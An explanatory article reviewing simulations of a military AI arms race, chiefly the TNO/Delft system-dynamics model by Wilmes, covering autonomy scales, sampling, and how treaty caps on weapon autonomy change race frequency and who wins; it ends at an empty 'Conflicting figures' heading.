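# Arms control, export limits and verification in simulations of a military AI arms race

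## What do simulations of a military AI arms race measure?

A simulation of a military AI arms race is a model or organised exercise in which rival states decide, over simulated years, how much to spend on weapons that can act with little or no human direction. Researchers run it, then change a rule (a treaty, an export ban, an inspection system) and run it again. They do this partly because there is so little history to study. The Cold War left a long record of two powers racing to build nuclear missiles, but no two states have run a race for autonomous weapons from start to finish, so researchers can't compare a real race under a treaty with one without.

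The model closest to this subject is one Laura Wilmes built at TNO, a Dutch applied research institute, and Delft University of Technology. *Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023) simulates 30 years of competition between a rich hegemon with a head start in technology and a poorer rising nation whose economy grows faster.

### The security dilemma

Arms race models usually start from the security dilemma, a term the scholar John Herz coined in 1950. One state's efforts to feel safer make another feel less safe, and the second state's response alarms the first.

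Suppose two neighbouring countries each own 1,000 armed drones, and each wants 10 per cent more than the other as a margin of safety. The first buys 100. The second responds by building up to 1,210, and the first then buys enough to reach 1,331. After ten purchases in all, the larger fleet has nearly 2,600 drones, although neither government planned an attack and neither is safer than at the start.

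If the first state wants *a* times the fleet it sees across the border, and the second wants *b* times, then one full exchange of moves multiplies the fleets by *a* × *b*. The fleets grow until money runs out if this product is above 1, while both states can let old drones retire without replacing them all if it is below 1. The product can exceed 1 even if neither state wants superiority. For example, if both want only to match each other, but one overestimates its rival's fleet by 25 per cent, the product is 1.25 and the fleets grow. Wilmes allows for errors of up to 25 per cent in either direction.

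Autonomous weapons make such errors easy because a drone that guards a border can also cross it. Its most threatening feature may also be in its software, since one drone may wait for an operator's order while another with an identical airframe chooses its own targets. A rival that cannot tell them apart has reason to assume that it faces the second kind. The Belfer Center's *U.S. China Relations* predicts a similar reaction to Replicator, an American programme to field autonomous weapons, which it expects will push China to produce more autonomous platforms and defences of its own.

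### How much the machine decides

To simulate a race for autonomy, a modeller needs a numerical measure of autonomy. The usual measure is the Sheridan-Verplank scale, which has ten levels for how work is divided between a person and a computer. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of underwater vehicles that people steer from a distance.

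At level 1 the computer gives no help. A drone operator at this level searches the video, picks the target and fires. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, so the software might mark a vehicle and fire once the operator agrees. At level 6 the computer goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts first and tells the person afterwards, with less obligation to do so at each level, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

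The difference between levels 5 and 6 explains why many writers equate level 5 with "meaningful human control", the phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. If the operator does nothing, the weapon fires at level 6 but not at level 5. Level 5 also requires a human decision before each attack, which fits Article 36's call for control "over individual attacks", as quoted by Roff and Moyes (2021) in *Meaningful Human Control*. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, proposed a shorter scale for weapons alone. Its third level matches level 5, since a program selects the target and a human must approve the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adopted Sharkey's list with small changes. At the next level up in their version, a program selects and engages targets while a supervisor can abort. Wilmes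 and van Waas (2024), in *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, follow the same convention when they set their simulated treaty limit at level 5.

Counting an operator's approval as human control is a convention, though, and a fairly generous one. Roff and Moyes point out that negotiators have not settled whether the control should be over the technology itself or the wider situation in which somebody uses it. An operator can also approve without much thought. Sharkey gives the example of a man firing a rifle, who looks like a hostile target until a glance around shows that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. The scale puts an operator at level 5 whether they had an hour and three camera angles or ten seconds and one blurred picture.

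Computer scientists have criticised the scale for years. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that it puts automation and human control at opposite ends of one line, when a good design can have plenty of both. He also quotes Sheridan, who said in 2000 that he was surprised people had taken the published levels so seriously. The more pressing problem for a simulation is that the levels are only a ranking, so the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 9 to 10. The TNO model nevertheless gives a weapon the same gain in effectiveness for each step. Wilmes calls that debatable, because a machine that starts offering options is a real help, while the gain from one that stops reporting back is less obvious.

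The TNO model tracks the average level of autonomy in each nation's fielded systems, and the path of that average over the years is the nation's autonomy trajectory. The average doesn't show how autonomy is distributed across those systems. An average of 5 could describe a fleet in which every drone is at level 5 and needs human permission to act, or one in which half the drones are at level 1 and half at level 9. A real weapon's level may also change. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, which can switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes as the mission requires.

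The level is therefore a rough measure, but it can still show a large shift from machines that need human approval to machines that act without it. That shift is what worries most people who want a treaty.

### Autonomy, numbers and money

A simulation can measure an arms race in at least three ways: how autonomous the weapons become, how many of them the nations build, and how much the nations spend. These can move in opposite directions, so whether a policy slowed the race can depend on which measure is used.

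Suppose, hypothetically, that a nation has 1,000 highly autonomous drones and 100 operators, one for every ten drones. A treaty then limits all drones to autonomy level 5, at which each drone needs its own operator, so the nation needs 1,000 operators. To make up for its lost edge in quality, the general staff asks for 500 more drones, which need 500 more operators. The drones are now less autonomous, but the fleet and the wage bill have grown. Wilmes reports the same mechanism in the simulated treaty, where the cap on quality leads the two nations to compete in numbers and, to some extent, in recruitment. Cutting a rival off from technology can have a similar side effect, because the rival's weapons stay less autonomous and it may have to hire and train more people to run them.

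Wilmes classes a run (one simulated history with its own set of starting values) as an arms race if at least one nation's defence spending, as a share of GDP, rises by more than 50 per cent within five years. A rise from 2 to 3.1 per cent of GDP in that time qualifies. The definition covers only spending, so a nation that moved its whole fleet from level 3 to level 9 on a steady budget would not meet it. A policy that produces fewer arms races by this definition may therefore have had no effect on autonomy.

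The test also measures defence spending as a share of GDP, which makes it lenient for fast-growing economies. An economy that grows by 7 per cent a year is 40 per cent larger after five years. If its government doubled the defence budget over that period, the share of GDP would rise by only about 43 per cent. The model would not count this as an arms race, even though neighbouring countries would see spending double.

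In the TNO model, the winner is the nation with the highest score in year 30, calculated by multiplying the number of systems it owns by their average effectiveness. A large fleet of mediocre drones can therefore outscore a small fleet of excellent ones, and the winning score alone is not enough to tell which kind of fleet won.

### The policies

Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* defines arms control as agreements between states to control weapons, or features of weapons, at any stage from research to use in battle. Some treaties restrict access to the underlying technology, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Others ban a weapon (anti-personnel mines), limit how many each side may own (the New START treaty on nuclear arms), or regulate its use. The treaty in the TNO model is an autonomy cap, an agreed ceiling on the level of autonomy that binds both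 nations. It limits a feature of weapons but not how many each side may build.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of a United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This description clearly covers level 7 and above on the ten-level scale. Whether it covers level 6, where a person can object but does not have to do anything, is debatable.

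Export limits don't require the targeted state's agreement. One government, or a group of them, refuses to sell the chips, sensors or other parts that a rival's weapons depend on. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that controls on AI hardware are already in force. In the TNO model, export limits are part of a wider denial strategy, in which one nation tries to cut off the other's funding, components or skilled staff. Because a treaty restrains both parties and a denial strategy targets only one, they can have very different effects on who ends up ahead, even when they reduce spending by the same amount.

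Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that inspectors could examine AI systems directly, a treaty could regulate features that outsiders can observe (such as a weapon's size, weight and payload), or states could restrict computing hardware. They also cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who pointed out that the openness needed to prove one side's compliance may also show the other side where to strike. The problem is severe for limits on autonomy, because the evidence that a drone waits for approval is in code that no army wants its enemy to read.

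National rules on human control bind only the state that adopts them. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) explains that the United States chose "judgment" over "control" because "control" might imply that a person must constantly steer the weapon. Such rules can be strict or loose. In a simulation, they usually require the nation that adopts them to use more people per weapon or give up some speed, and the modeller watches whether it falls behind.

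### The kinds of simulation

The oldest kind of arms race simulation uses coupled equations. In the version that the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson made famous, each side arms faster when its rival has more weapons and slower when its own arsenal becomes a burden. The equation for one side is d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*, where *x* and *y* are the two arsenals, *k* is how strongly the side reacts to its rival's arsenal, *a* is how strongly the cost of its own arsenal slows it, and *g* is a standing grievance. The equation for *y* has the same form, with *x* and *y* swapped. Researchers still extend the idea. *A fuzzy systems approach to modeling the US-China arms race* (2024) combines differential equations with fuzzy logic, which allows calculation with vague quantities such as "fairly threatened". *A mathematical model of arm races* (2025) separates each side's true military strength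 from its estimated strength.

System dynamics, the method of the TNO model, uses equations too, but organises them around stocks and flows. A stock is anything that accumulates, such as drones in service. Flows add to it or subtract from it, as when new drones are delivered and worn-out ones are retired. Feedback connects the stocks, so that one nation's fleet affects the other's orders. The method also includes delays, which matter because a government may still be receiving weapons that it ordered against a threat from five years ago.

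Evolutionary games leave out the detailed budgets and follow a population of players with different strategies, such as careful and reckless. Strategies with higher payoffs spread as other players copy them. Researchers can add a fine or a treaty to the payoffs and see which strategy becomes the most common.

In role-play, people act as governments and respond to events that the organisers feed them. They can bluff, misread each other or invent a move that a mathematical model would not include, but organisers cannot rerun the same session a thousand times. Some researchers now use language models as the players. They describe a state's situation to the model, ask it to choose an action, and report the consequences back for the next turn. These simulations are easy to repeat, but the model's choices may not resemble those of a real cabinet, because they depend on its training and on the wording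 of the instructions.

These methods show what follows if their assumptions hold, and in this field many of the assumptions are guesses, so none of the results is a forecast. Wilmes ran the TNO model 5,000 times without any policy, drawing the starting values evenly from wide ranges. For example, the share of the military budget that goes to autonomous systems could be anywhere from 0.1 per cent to 90 per cent, and a nation was as likely to start at 85 per cent as at 5 per cent. If 40 per cent of such runs end in an arms race, that figure is the share of sampled combinations that led to a race, not the chance of one between any two real countries. Wilmes says explicitly that the numbers are not predictions.

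Comparisons between runs are a bit more trustworthy. When runs with and without a treaty use the same input ranges, the difference in their results is some evidence of the treaty's effect, at least within the model. But the results don't cover anything the model leaves out. The TNO model contains no war, diplomacy, trade or third countries. Every policy in it also succeeds, so it can't be used to study what happens when somebody cheats.

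Direct simulation evidence on weapon autonomy is scarce. Wilmes and van Waas found "scant research" of this kind when they wrote, and their article reports on the same model as the thesis, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. The recent equation models concern arms races in general. Evolutionary games and role-play can show how rivals respond to a penalty, an inspection or a sudden crisis, but the reader has to infer how those responses would affect the autonomy of their weapons.

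## How does the TNO model produce an arms race and a path of autonomy?

The TNO model grew out of a teaching tool about nuclear weapons. In 1984, after a trip to Moscow, the MIT engineer Jay Forrester wrote a small computer model of two countries in an arms race, and his colleagues turned it into a workshop for students, teachers and defence officials. In the first exercise described in Kreutzer's *A Microcomputer Workshop Exploring The Dynamics of Arms Races*, two countries start with 100 units of arms each, see each other's arsenals accurately and want only parity, so their arsenals stay the same. Then one country begins to overestimate the other's arsenal by 10 per cent. Both still want parity, but their arsenals keep growing. In a later exercise with more realistic errors, the arsenals still grow even though each country aims to stay 15 per cent below the other. They shrink only when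 both countries accept having 50 per cent less than the other.

Kreutzer called these simulations "a logical exercise" and warned against reading them as proposals. Wilmes started from a version that Willem Auping, her supervisor at Delft, had built, and kept many of its original inputs. She added the quality of the weapons, the people who operate them and a more detailed defence budget. Her model has three connected submodels: race for the number of weapons, technology for their quality, and planning for money and staff. Each nation has its own copy of all three, and the copies differ only in their numerical values.

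### From a rival's fleet to a bigger budget

Suppose the hegemon has 2,000 autonomous systems in service or under development. (The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps are the model's.) The rising nation's planners take three to nine months to notice these systems, and they overestimate their number at 2,200. They multiply this estimate by their desired margin of superiority, which is the number of systems they want for each one they think the hegemon has. With a margin of 1.2, they want 2,640 systems. They have 1,200, so they are 1,440 short.

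The shortfall is *m* × *b* × *R* − *c* × *O*, where *R* is the rival's fleet, *O* is the nation's own fleet, *m* is the desired margin, and *b* and *c* are the errors in judging *R* and *O*. Each error is a multiplier between 0.75 and 1.25. At worst, a government overestimates its rival's fleet by 25 per cent and underestimates its own by 25 per cent. If the fleets are equal, it will then believe that the rival has two-thirds more systems.

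The desired margin changes during the run, depending on how the two nations compare in the quality of their autonomous systems, the size of their military personnel and the size of their other forces. A nation wants more drones to compensate if its rival has better drones or a larger army. Hiring thousands of drone operators therefore makes a nation look more threatening, even if it buys no more drones. The margin adjusts with a delay of 0.7 to 2 years, which is the nation's reaction time.

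The government then takes another 0.7 to 2 years to authorise the new systems, and procurement takes 2 to 10 years more. With average delays at every stage, the new systems enter service about four to fifteen years after the build-up that prompted them. The rival may respond much sooner, because its planners also count systems that are still under development. Meanwhile, old systems wear out. Kreutzer reports that a defence contractor who tried the MIT version noticed at once that a country needs a constant stream of orders just to stay even.

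The planning submodel then determines how each nation funds its orders. Each nation starts with a defence budget of 1 to 5 per cent of GDP and spends part of it on autonomous systems. If that part doesn't cover the orders, the government takes money from its other forces and raises the share of GDP that goes to defence. It also has to recruit, train and pay the operators and maintainers for the larger fleet. A large enough shortfall therefore causes a jump in defence spending, which Wilmes counts as an arms race.

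In Richardson's equation, a nation builds up its arms more slowly as its own arsenal becomes a burden. Heavy spending in the TNO model leaves less money for the nation's other forces, but it doesn't affect GDP, which grows at a preset rate.

### How a fleet becomes more autonomous

The technology submodel gives each nation two curves that rise over the 30 years. One represents progress in AI and sets the highest level of autonomy the nation could build into a new system. The other represents general technological sophistication, which depends on parts such as semiconductors and sensors. Both are S-curves, so progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again near a ceiling. Wilmes gave each curve two shape parameters with values from 1 to 20 and adjusted the formula until the curves behaved as she expected, rather than fitting them to a record of real weapons.

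The fleet lags behind the curve because new technology arrives only in new systems. The model tracks the autonomy that each delivery adds and each retirement removes. Suppose a nation has 1,000 drones with an average autonomy level of 2. If it retires 40 of them in a year and receives 100 new drones at level 6, the average rises to only about 2.4. If a nation with 200 drones at level 2 retires 8 and receives the same 100 new ones, its average rises to about 3.4.

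This arithmetic helps the rising nation, which starts with the smaller fleet. Wilmes and van Waas likewise describe the hegemon as "less agile, due to its larger initial stock". Service life can also help the rising nation. The hegemon's autonomous systems last 20 to 30 years, and the rising nation's last 5 to 25. Wilmes intended the longer life as a sign of quality, but it also keeps old technology in the fleet for longer.

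A fleet's average autonomy can lag well behind the level that AI allows. In one of Wilmes's runs, a nation's fleet first averaged level 5 in year 24, when AI already allowed level 7. It is debatable whether real fleets would lag this much. In the account, a machine keeps its autonomy level until it retires, as it would an engine or an airframe, but a real drone might gain a level through a software update.

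Wilmes set the S-curves from outside the model, on the grounds that civilian demand drives much of the research. This is defensible, but it means that a nation that doubles its spending gets more systems, and newer ones sooner, without speeding up the underlying science. The simulated treaty holds back each nation's AI curve, at level 5, but only because Wilmes wrote that effect into the policy. The model can therefore show how such a limit affects the two nations' weapons, but not whether a real treaty would slow AI research in general, for instance because companies lose military contracts. In the model, an arms race affects the path of autonomy only by changing how quickly new systems replace or outnumber old ones.

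### The 5,000 runs

Each run covers 30 years in steps of 1/256 of a year, or about a day and a half. More than 60 inputs vary from run to run. These are the ranges that matter most:

| Input | Hegemon | Rising nation |
|---|---|---|
| GDP at the start | $2–20 trillion | $0.8–2 trillion |
| GDP growth per year | 1–7% | 5–10% |
| Initial defence budget, share of GDP | 1–5% | 1–5% |
| Share of military budget for autonomous systems | 0.1–90% | 0.1–90% |
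| Autonomous systems at the start | 1,000–5,000 | 100–1,500 |
| Other military capabilities at the start | 100,000–200,000 | 10,000–150,000 |
| Average level of autonomy at the start (1 = full autonomy) | 0.1–0.2 | 0.01–0.1 |
| Procurement delay | 2–10 years | 2–10 years |
| Reaction time | 0.7–2 years | 0.7–2 years |
| Base number of operators per system | 0.5–10 | 0.01–2 |
| Maintainers per system | 0.01–5 | 0.01–5 |
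| Training time per person | 1–5 years | 1–2 years |

Wilmes derived the ranges for GDP, defence budgets, training costs and initial stocks from data on countries of different sizes. The delays, service lives, staffing needs and errors of perception are estimates. The model represents ethics through the staffing ranges. The hegemon wants more human control, so it usually needs more operators per system and trains them for longer.

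With every GDP input in the table at its midpoint, the rising nation's economy grows from about an eighth the size of the hegemon's to more than a third over 30 years. Wilmes describes the hegemon as the faster buyer of weapons, but her range for the delay in buying autonomous systems is the same for both nations. Her ranges give the hegemon a faster rate only for its other forces.

She used Latin hypercube sampling to choose the starting values. For 5,000 runs, the software divides the range of each input into 5,000 equal slices and draws one value from each slice. It then combines the values for different inputs at random. The first run might get a high growth rate for the hegemon, a short reaction time for the rising nation and a middling procurement delay for both. This method prevents the values from bunching up in one part of a range and leaving gaps elsewhere, as ordinary random draws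 can.

It covers each input evenly, but it can't cover all the combinations. If 60 inputs could each be only high or low, there would be more than a billion billion combinations. The 5,000 runs cover a tiny fraction of those, but they are enough to estimate an overall share. A figure of 40 per cent would vary by about 1.4 percentage points either way because of random sampling.

Wilmes made 1,000 runs for each policy, which raises that margin to about 3 points, so a difference of a point or two between policies means very little. The software she used, EMA Workbench, runs each policy through the same set of scenarios, according to its *General Introduction*. If she ran her policies together this way, no policy had an easier set of starting values than another.

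### How often the nations race

Without any policy, about 40 per cent of the runs end in an arms race. Wilmes and van Waas suggest in their abstract that "most simulation runs" do, but their results give the lower figure. In about 79 per cent of the races, both nations raise their defence spending past the threshold. The hegemon alone does so in about 9 per cent and the rising nation alone in about 13 per cent.

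A typical race begins with the rising nation far behind in numbers. It buys new systems to close the gap, and for a while the hegemon may do little because its own systems are better. The hegemon starts buying heavily when the rising nation approaches or passes it in quality. Spending on both sides may level off if the hegemon narrowly keeps its lead, but can climb until the end of the run if it loses that lead. If the rising nation never produces good systems, the hegemon may not join the race at all.

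Wilmes plots one run in which the rising nation's average level of autonomy grows faster than the hegemon's and overtakes it around year 17, a little past the halfway point. The rising nation keeps buying after it takes the lead because the hegemon still has a larger economy and larger conventional forces, and is recruiting many more people to run its less autonomous fleet. All of these factor into the rising nation's desired margin. The hegemon responds to the rising nation's better drones, and both defence budgets rise steeply.

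In a different run, the hegemon reaches full autonomy, also around year 17, while the rising nation stays far behind. The number of weapons again grows explosively. Wilmes doubts that this run is realistic, because the hegemon's level is more than twice its rival's from year 8 onwards, and a real government that far behind would probably reconsider the contest. In the model, a nation that feels threatened can only respond by building.

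### Who wins

The score that decides the winner in year 30 is a fleet's size times its average effectiveness, which combines autonomy with technological sophistication. Wilmes gives autonomy a weight between 0.5 and 1. If sophistication gets the remaining weight, autonomy counts at least as much as sophistication in every run.

For example, 6,000 systems with an effectiveness of 0.5 score 3,000, and 8,000 systems with an effectiveness of 0.4 score 3,200. The second nation wins, and the size of its lead does not matter. The score excludes tanks, ships, soldiers and everything else the nations have, as well as the cost of the fleet and which nation was ahead in the first 29 years. Since the model contains no fighting, "winning" means only that a nation has the stronger autonomous force on the last day.

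By this measure, the hegemon wins 50 per cent of the runs without an arms race. It wins 22 per cent of the runs with a two-sided race, 24 per cent of those where it alone drives the race and 32 per cent of those where the rising nation alone does. Wilmes's thesis puts the total for all races at 24 per cent, while the article by Wilmes and van Waas puts it at 26 per cent. The thesis's total fits better, because the article repeats the thesis's breakdown by type of race, which gives a weighted average of about 24 per cent.

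Across all the baseline runs, the hegemon wins about 40 per cent of the time, even though it starts richer, better armed and more advanced.

Wilmes concludes that the hegemon should stay out of arms races because it does better in runs without one, but this doesn't follow from the percentages alone. The runs with a race had different starting values, such as faster AI development in the rising nation. Faster development could well cause both the race and the hegemon's defeat, in which case the hegemon would lose even if it refused to race. A test of the advice would be to repeat the runs that ended in a race, stop the hegemon from responding, and see how often it won.

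### Conditions and forecasts

Wilmes and van Waas defend the model by saying that it is meant to investigate the conditions under which arms races occur, not to predict them accurately. Wilmes also says that readers should take the extreme spending figures "with a grain of salt". This is a fair answer to the complaint that the numbers are unrealistic, because a model's estimate of the cost of a race can be badly wrong while its finding that quick reactions make a race more likely is still correct.

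The finding that 40 per cent of runs are arms races is less convincing because most of those races come from unrealistic runs. In about 29 per cent of all runs, including the one with the crossover in year 17, at least one nation spends more than 46 per cent of its GDP on defence, the threshold above which Wilmes considers spending extreme. All of these runs are arms races, and they make up at least two-thirds of the total. Among the runs that stay below the threshold, only 15 to 20 per cent are races. The 40 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on governments that spend about half of national income on their armed forces, which does no damage to the economy in this model.

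Wilmes also tested the model with more extreme inputs, halving the lowest values and doubling the highest. Spending then passed 46 per cent of GDP in about 63 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of runs were arms races. She still judged the model fit for purpose, because the conditions that lead to runaway spending may indicate when a rivalry could escalate.

The even sampling adds to the problem. Half of the runs start with a hegemon that spends more than 45 per cent of its military budget on autonomous systems, and only about one in 80 starts with both nations below 10 per cent. Wilmes sampled evenly to explore everything the model can do, including unlikely futures, and that makes sense for this purpose. But different, equally arbitrary ranges would have produced a different share of races.

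To identify the conditions that lead to an arms race, Wilmes used the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that gradually trims the input ranges until most of the remaining runs are races. It found a plausible rule, which is that a race is likely when both nations react quickly, the rising nation starts with small armed forces, and the rising nation slightly overestimates the hegemon's fleet. However, this rule accounts for only about a quarter of the races.

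For the rest, Wilmes compared the average value of each input in runs with and without a race. This is a reasonable fallback, but examining one input at a time can miss combinations, such as a fast reaction that matters only when the rival's AI is also advancing quickly. Some of the findings are also hard to reconcile. The hegemon's economy grows faster than average in runs with a race, yet more slowly than average in the most extreme races. Wilmes reads this as support for the theory that declining and rising powers tend to clash.

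The other checks on the model are fairly weak. Wilmes compared its races with three conditions that the political scientist William Caspary set out in 1967: military insecurity, an economic burden, and grievances. The races meet the burden condition by definition, as she acknowledges, because she identifies them by their spending. For grievances, she relies on the short reaction times, which she interprets as a sign of urgency. Neither of these two comparisons could easily have failed, and the validation doesn't test the model against the spending record of a real arms race.

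The experts who helped to design and check the model all worked in defence in the Netherlands. Most were at TNO, and the others came from the Netherlands Defence Academy, the Dutch army's robotics unit and companies that make autonomous systems. Wilmes also approached people from other backgrounds, but couldn't arrange interviews with politicians or peace organisations. She admits that both simulated nations therefore follow Western assumptions about what counts as a threat or as winning. The article later passed peer review, but NATO STO Review's *Foreword* (2024) describes the reviewers as military operations researchers, so they came from much the same profession.

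The model omits several things that might calm a rivalry, such as diplomacy or a third country that mediates. Wilmes had included trade in an early diagram, where it could reduce tension by making the economies depend on each other or increase it by making one nation richer. She dropped it because rivals wouldn't sell each other autonomous weapons, but that also removed trade in everything else. The model also leaves out wars and alliances, which could push spending up. On balance it probably makes races too easy to start, but finding out by how much would require adding these things and running it again.

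In the model, the policies always succeed and cost nothing. When one nation cuts off another's supply of components, none are smuggled in, and the nation imposing the ban loses no exports. Wilmes and van Waas point out that governments might pay for such operations out of their defence budgets. Some races that now look one-sided would then become two-sided, because the nation trying to stop its rival would also be spending more.

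## What happens when both nations agree to cap autonomy?

The treaty in the TNO model caps autonomy at level 5, where a weapon may act on its own suggestion only after a person approves. Wilmes tested three starting points. The early cap applies from the first day of the simulation. The midway cap applies from year 15, and a nation already above level 5 has to come back down. The "adapting" cap binds both nations as soon as either one's fleet reaches an average of level 5. Both nations comply fully in all three cases.

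The early cap makes no difference at first, because both fleets start well below the limit and even the systems the hegemon is developing are only at level 2.5 to 3. It can take years before either nation can build anything the treaty forbids, and if AI advances slowly enough, neither nation ever reaches that point.

### How the caps change the path of autonomy

The treaty applies only to new weapons, so its timing matters. Under the early cap, neither nation builds a system above level 5, so the average can't exceed that level. The average can exceed level 5 under the adapting cap, which may start later. In the run that Wilmes plots for the hegemon, it takes effect only in year 24, when AI already allows level 7.

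Suppose the hegemon has 2,000 systems at that moment, averaging level 5, and another 500 in development at level 7. Those 500 still enter service, so the average rises to 5.4 after the treaty takes effect. It then drifts back towards 5 only as new level-5 systems replace retiring ones. The hegemon's systems last 20 to 30 years, so perhaps a fifth of them retire in the six years before the simulation ends.

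Much of this delay comes from basing the trigger on an average, because a fleet that averages level 5 probably contains many weapons above it. A treaty that took effect when either nation first fielded a single weapon above level 5 would start earlier in the same run, though Wilmes didn't test one. Software updates could make real drones comply with the cap sooner, but a later update could undo the change just as fast.

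The ceiling on new systems is an assumption of the policy, not a result of the simulation. Wilmes's tables show counts of races and winners but not final levels of autonomy, so the plotted run is the main evidence on how a treaty's timing affects autonomy over time.

### Fewer arms races

All three caps lead to fewer arms races than no policy does:

| Policy | Runs with an arms race | Races the hegemon wins | Runs without a race that the hegemon wins | Overall win share |
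|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 40% | 24% | 50% | 39.6% |
| Early cap (year 0) | 24% | 10% | 50% | 40.4% |
| Midway cap (year 15) | 30% | 15% | 50% | 39.5% |
| Adapting cap (when a fleet reaches level 5) | 32% | 10% | 48% | 35.8% |

The first three columns of figures are from Wilmes. The last column shows the share of all runs, with or without a race, that the hegemon wins. It is calculated from the first three by weighting each win rate by how common that kind of run is.

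The early cap removes two-fifths of the races. The midway cap's six-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce with 1,000 runs per policy, although Wilmes describes its results as more or less the same. The two-point gap between the midway and adapting caps could easily be due to chance.

The reduction probably occurs because races in this model escalate when the rising nation approaches or overtakes the hegemon in quality. With an early cap, it can still catch up, but neither nation can pull far ahead in autonomy. The cap may therefore mainly remove the least realistic races, those with extreme defence spending, because in these runs the rising nation typically overtakes the hegemon in autonomy and a cap leaves less room for that. Wilmes doesn't report how many of these runs remain under each cap. If their removal accounts for most of the 16-point drop, the cap would have a smaller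 effect on a plausible rivalry.

### From quality to numbers

Wilmes's own explanation focuses on the races that remain. A nation with better weapons than its rival can tolerate having fewer of them, but not once both are capped at level 5. For example, if the hegemon has 1,000 drones at level 8, the rising nation has 1,200 at level 5, and autonomy alone determines effectiveness, the hegemon scores 800 and its rival 600. A cap at level 5 cuts the hegemon's score to 500, and it needs more than 200 extra drones to regain the lead.

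The cap also makes both nations hire more operators, and each sees the other's hiring as a threat. Wilmes compares this recruiting race with conscription in Taiwan, South Korea and Finland. The comparison is loose, since all three had conscription long before they had armed drones.

Real treaties have shifted competition in a similar way. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 limited battleships, and the scholar Hedley Bull wrote that it "channelled competition into the field of cruisers, destroyers, and submarines" (quoted in Gray, 1974, *The Urge to Compete*). Within two years, all the signatories were building cruisers up to the treaty's limits, and by the late 1920s this competition was causing serious friction between Britain and the United States.

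But substitution can't be the main effect of the cap in the TNO model. The early cap produces the fewest races and the adapting cap the most. If closing off competition in quality caused more races, the early cap would produce the most, because it applies from the start. It seems that the nations are calmer when neither fears a rival whose weapons are far more autonomous, and that this outweighs the turn to numbers. Wilmes notes that a less capable fleet should look less threatening, but she gives this little weight in her conclusions. Wilmes and van Waas write in their 2024 article that removing the option to compete on quality "exacerbates arms races" in the model, but in their results the share of runs with a race falls from 40 to 29 per cent.

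The cap also doesn't restrict technological sophistication, such as better sensors or chips, so a nation that gives sophistication and autonomy equal weight can still compete on half of what makes a weapon effective. Fleets may also grow without spending rising enough to count as a race. Wilmes doesn't compare fleet sizes with and without a cap, so it is unclear how much substitution takes place.

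A shift towards larger numbers of weapons could be dangerous even if spending stays flat. In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that a race is more likely to end in war if it is short and if it is about quantity rather than quality. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editors classified the 13 races he listed, drawing on the judgement of Charles Fairbanks and others. Five ended in war, and the editors classed four of those as quantitative and the fifth as a mixture.

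Four of the five races ended in the Second World War and the other in the First, so the apparently strong support for Huntington comes from only two wars. Gray thought such lists had not been very valuable so far. He also noted a dispute over when the Anglo-German naval race ended. Huntington had it ending peacefully in 1912, but others would extend it to the outbreak of war in 1914. The TNO model contains no war, so it can't help decide whether races in numbers are more dangerous.

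### Does a cap hurt the hegemon?

Wilmes concludes that a cap is a bad deal for the hegemon and that the rising nation should encourage one. Her evidence is that the hegemon's share of races won falls from 24 per cent to 10 or 15 per cent, which is too large a fall to be chance. But the cap also changes which runs count as races, so the percentages describe different groups of runs.

Out of every 1,000 runs without any policy, 400 are races. The hegemon wins 96 of these and 300 of the other 600, for a total of 396. With the early cap, only 240 runs are races, and the hegemon wins 24 of them and 380 of the other 760, for a total of 404. It wins 72 fewer races but 80 more of the runs without one. With the midway cap, it wins 395 runs. Both totals are close enough to 396 that the differences could be due to chance.

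The early cap may not change the winner of any run. Suppose that 160 runs stop being races because spending rises more slowly, and that each has the same winner as before. For the hegemon to win only 24 of the remaining 240 races, it must have won 72 of those 160 runs. Its record without a race would then be 372 wins in 760 runs, or 49 per cent, close to the reported 50 per cent. The drop in its win rate in races from 24 to 10 per cent is therefore what we would expect if the cap prevented races in the closer contests but not in the lopsided ones. The totals can't prove this, because gains and losses in different runs may cancel out. To test it, a researcher would have to compare each run with and without the cap, using the same starting values.

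The hegemon's reaction times in the thesis support this reading. Wilmes finds that they are shorter in races under the early cap than in races without a policy, and she uses this to explain why the hegemon gets into races sooner and more often. But she sets reaction time before each run, so a treaty can't change it. More likely, many runs with a slower hegemon are no longer races under the cap, which leaves the faster ones in the average.

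Under the adapting cap, the hegemon wins 32 of 320 races and about 326 of the other 680 runs, or about 358 of 1,000 in total. The drop of nearly four points is close to what chance could produce, so it is fairly weak evidence that the cap harms the hegemon. It is consistent with Wilmes and van Waas, who report that the hegemon does worst when the limit applies only after a nation has passed level 5, but don't explain why. Perhaps the rising nation's smaller fleet gains more from the years of unrestricted building before the cap, and the hegemon can no longer respond with more autonomous systems once the cap applies.

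Wilmes's conclusion therefore has some support for one of the three caps. She judges policies by how few races they produce and how often the hegemon wins. By that test, the early cap is better than no treaty, because the rate of races is 16 points lower and the hegemon wins about as often. The rising nation gains nothing from the early cap, but might gain a little from the adapting one.

### Conflicting figures

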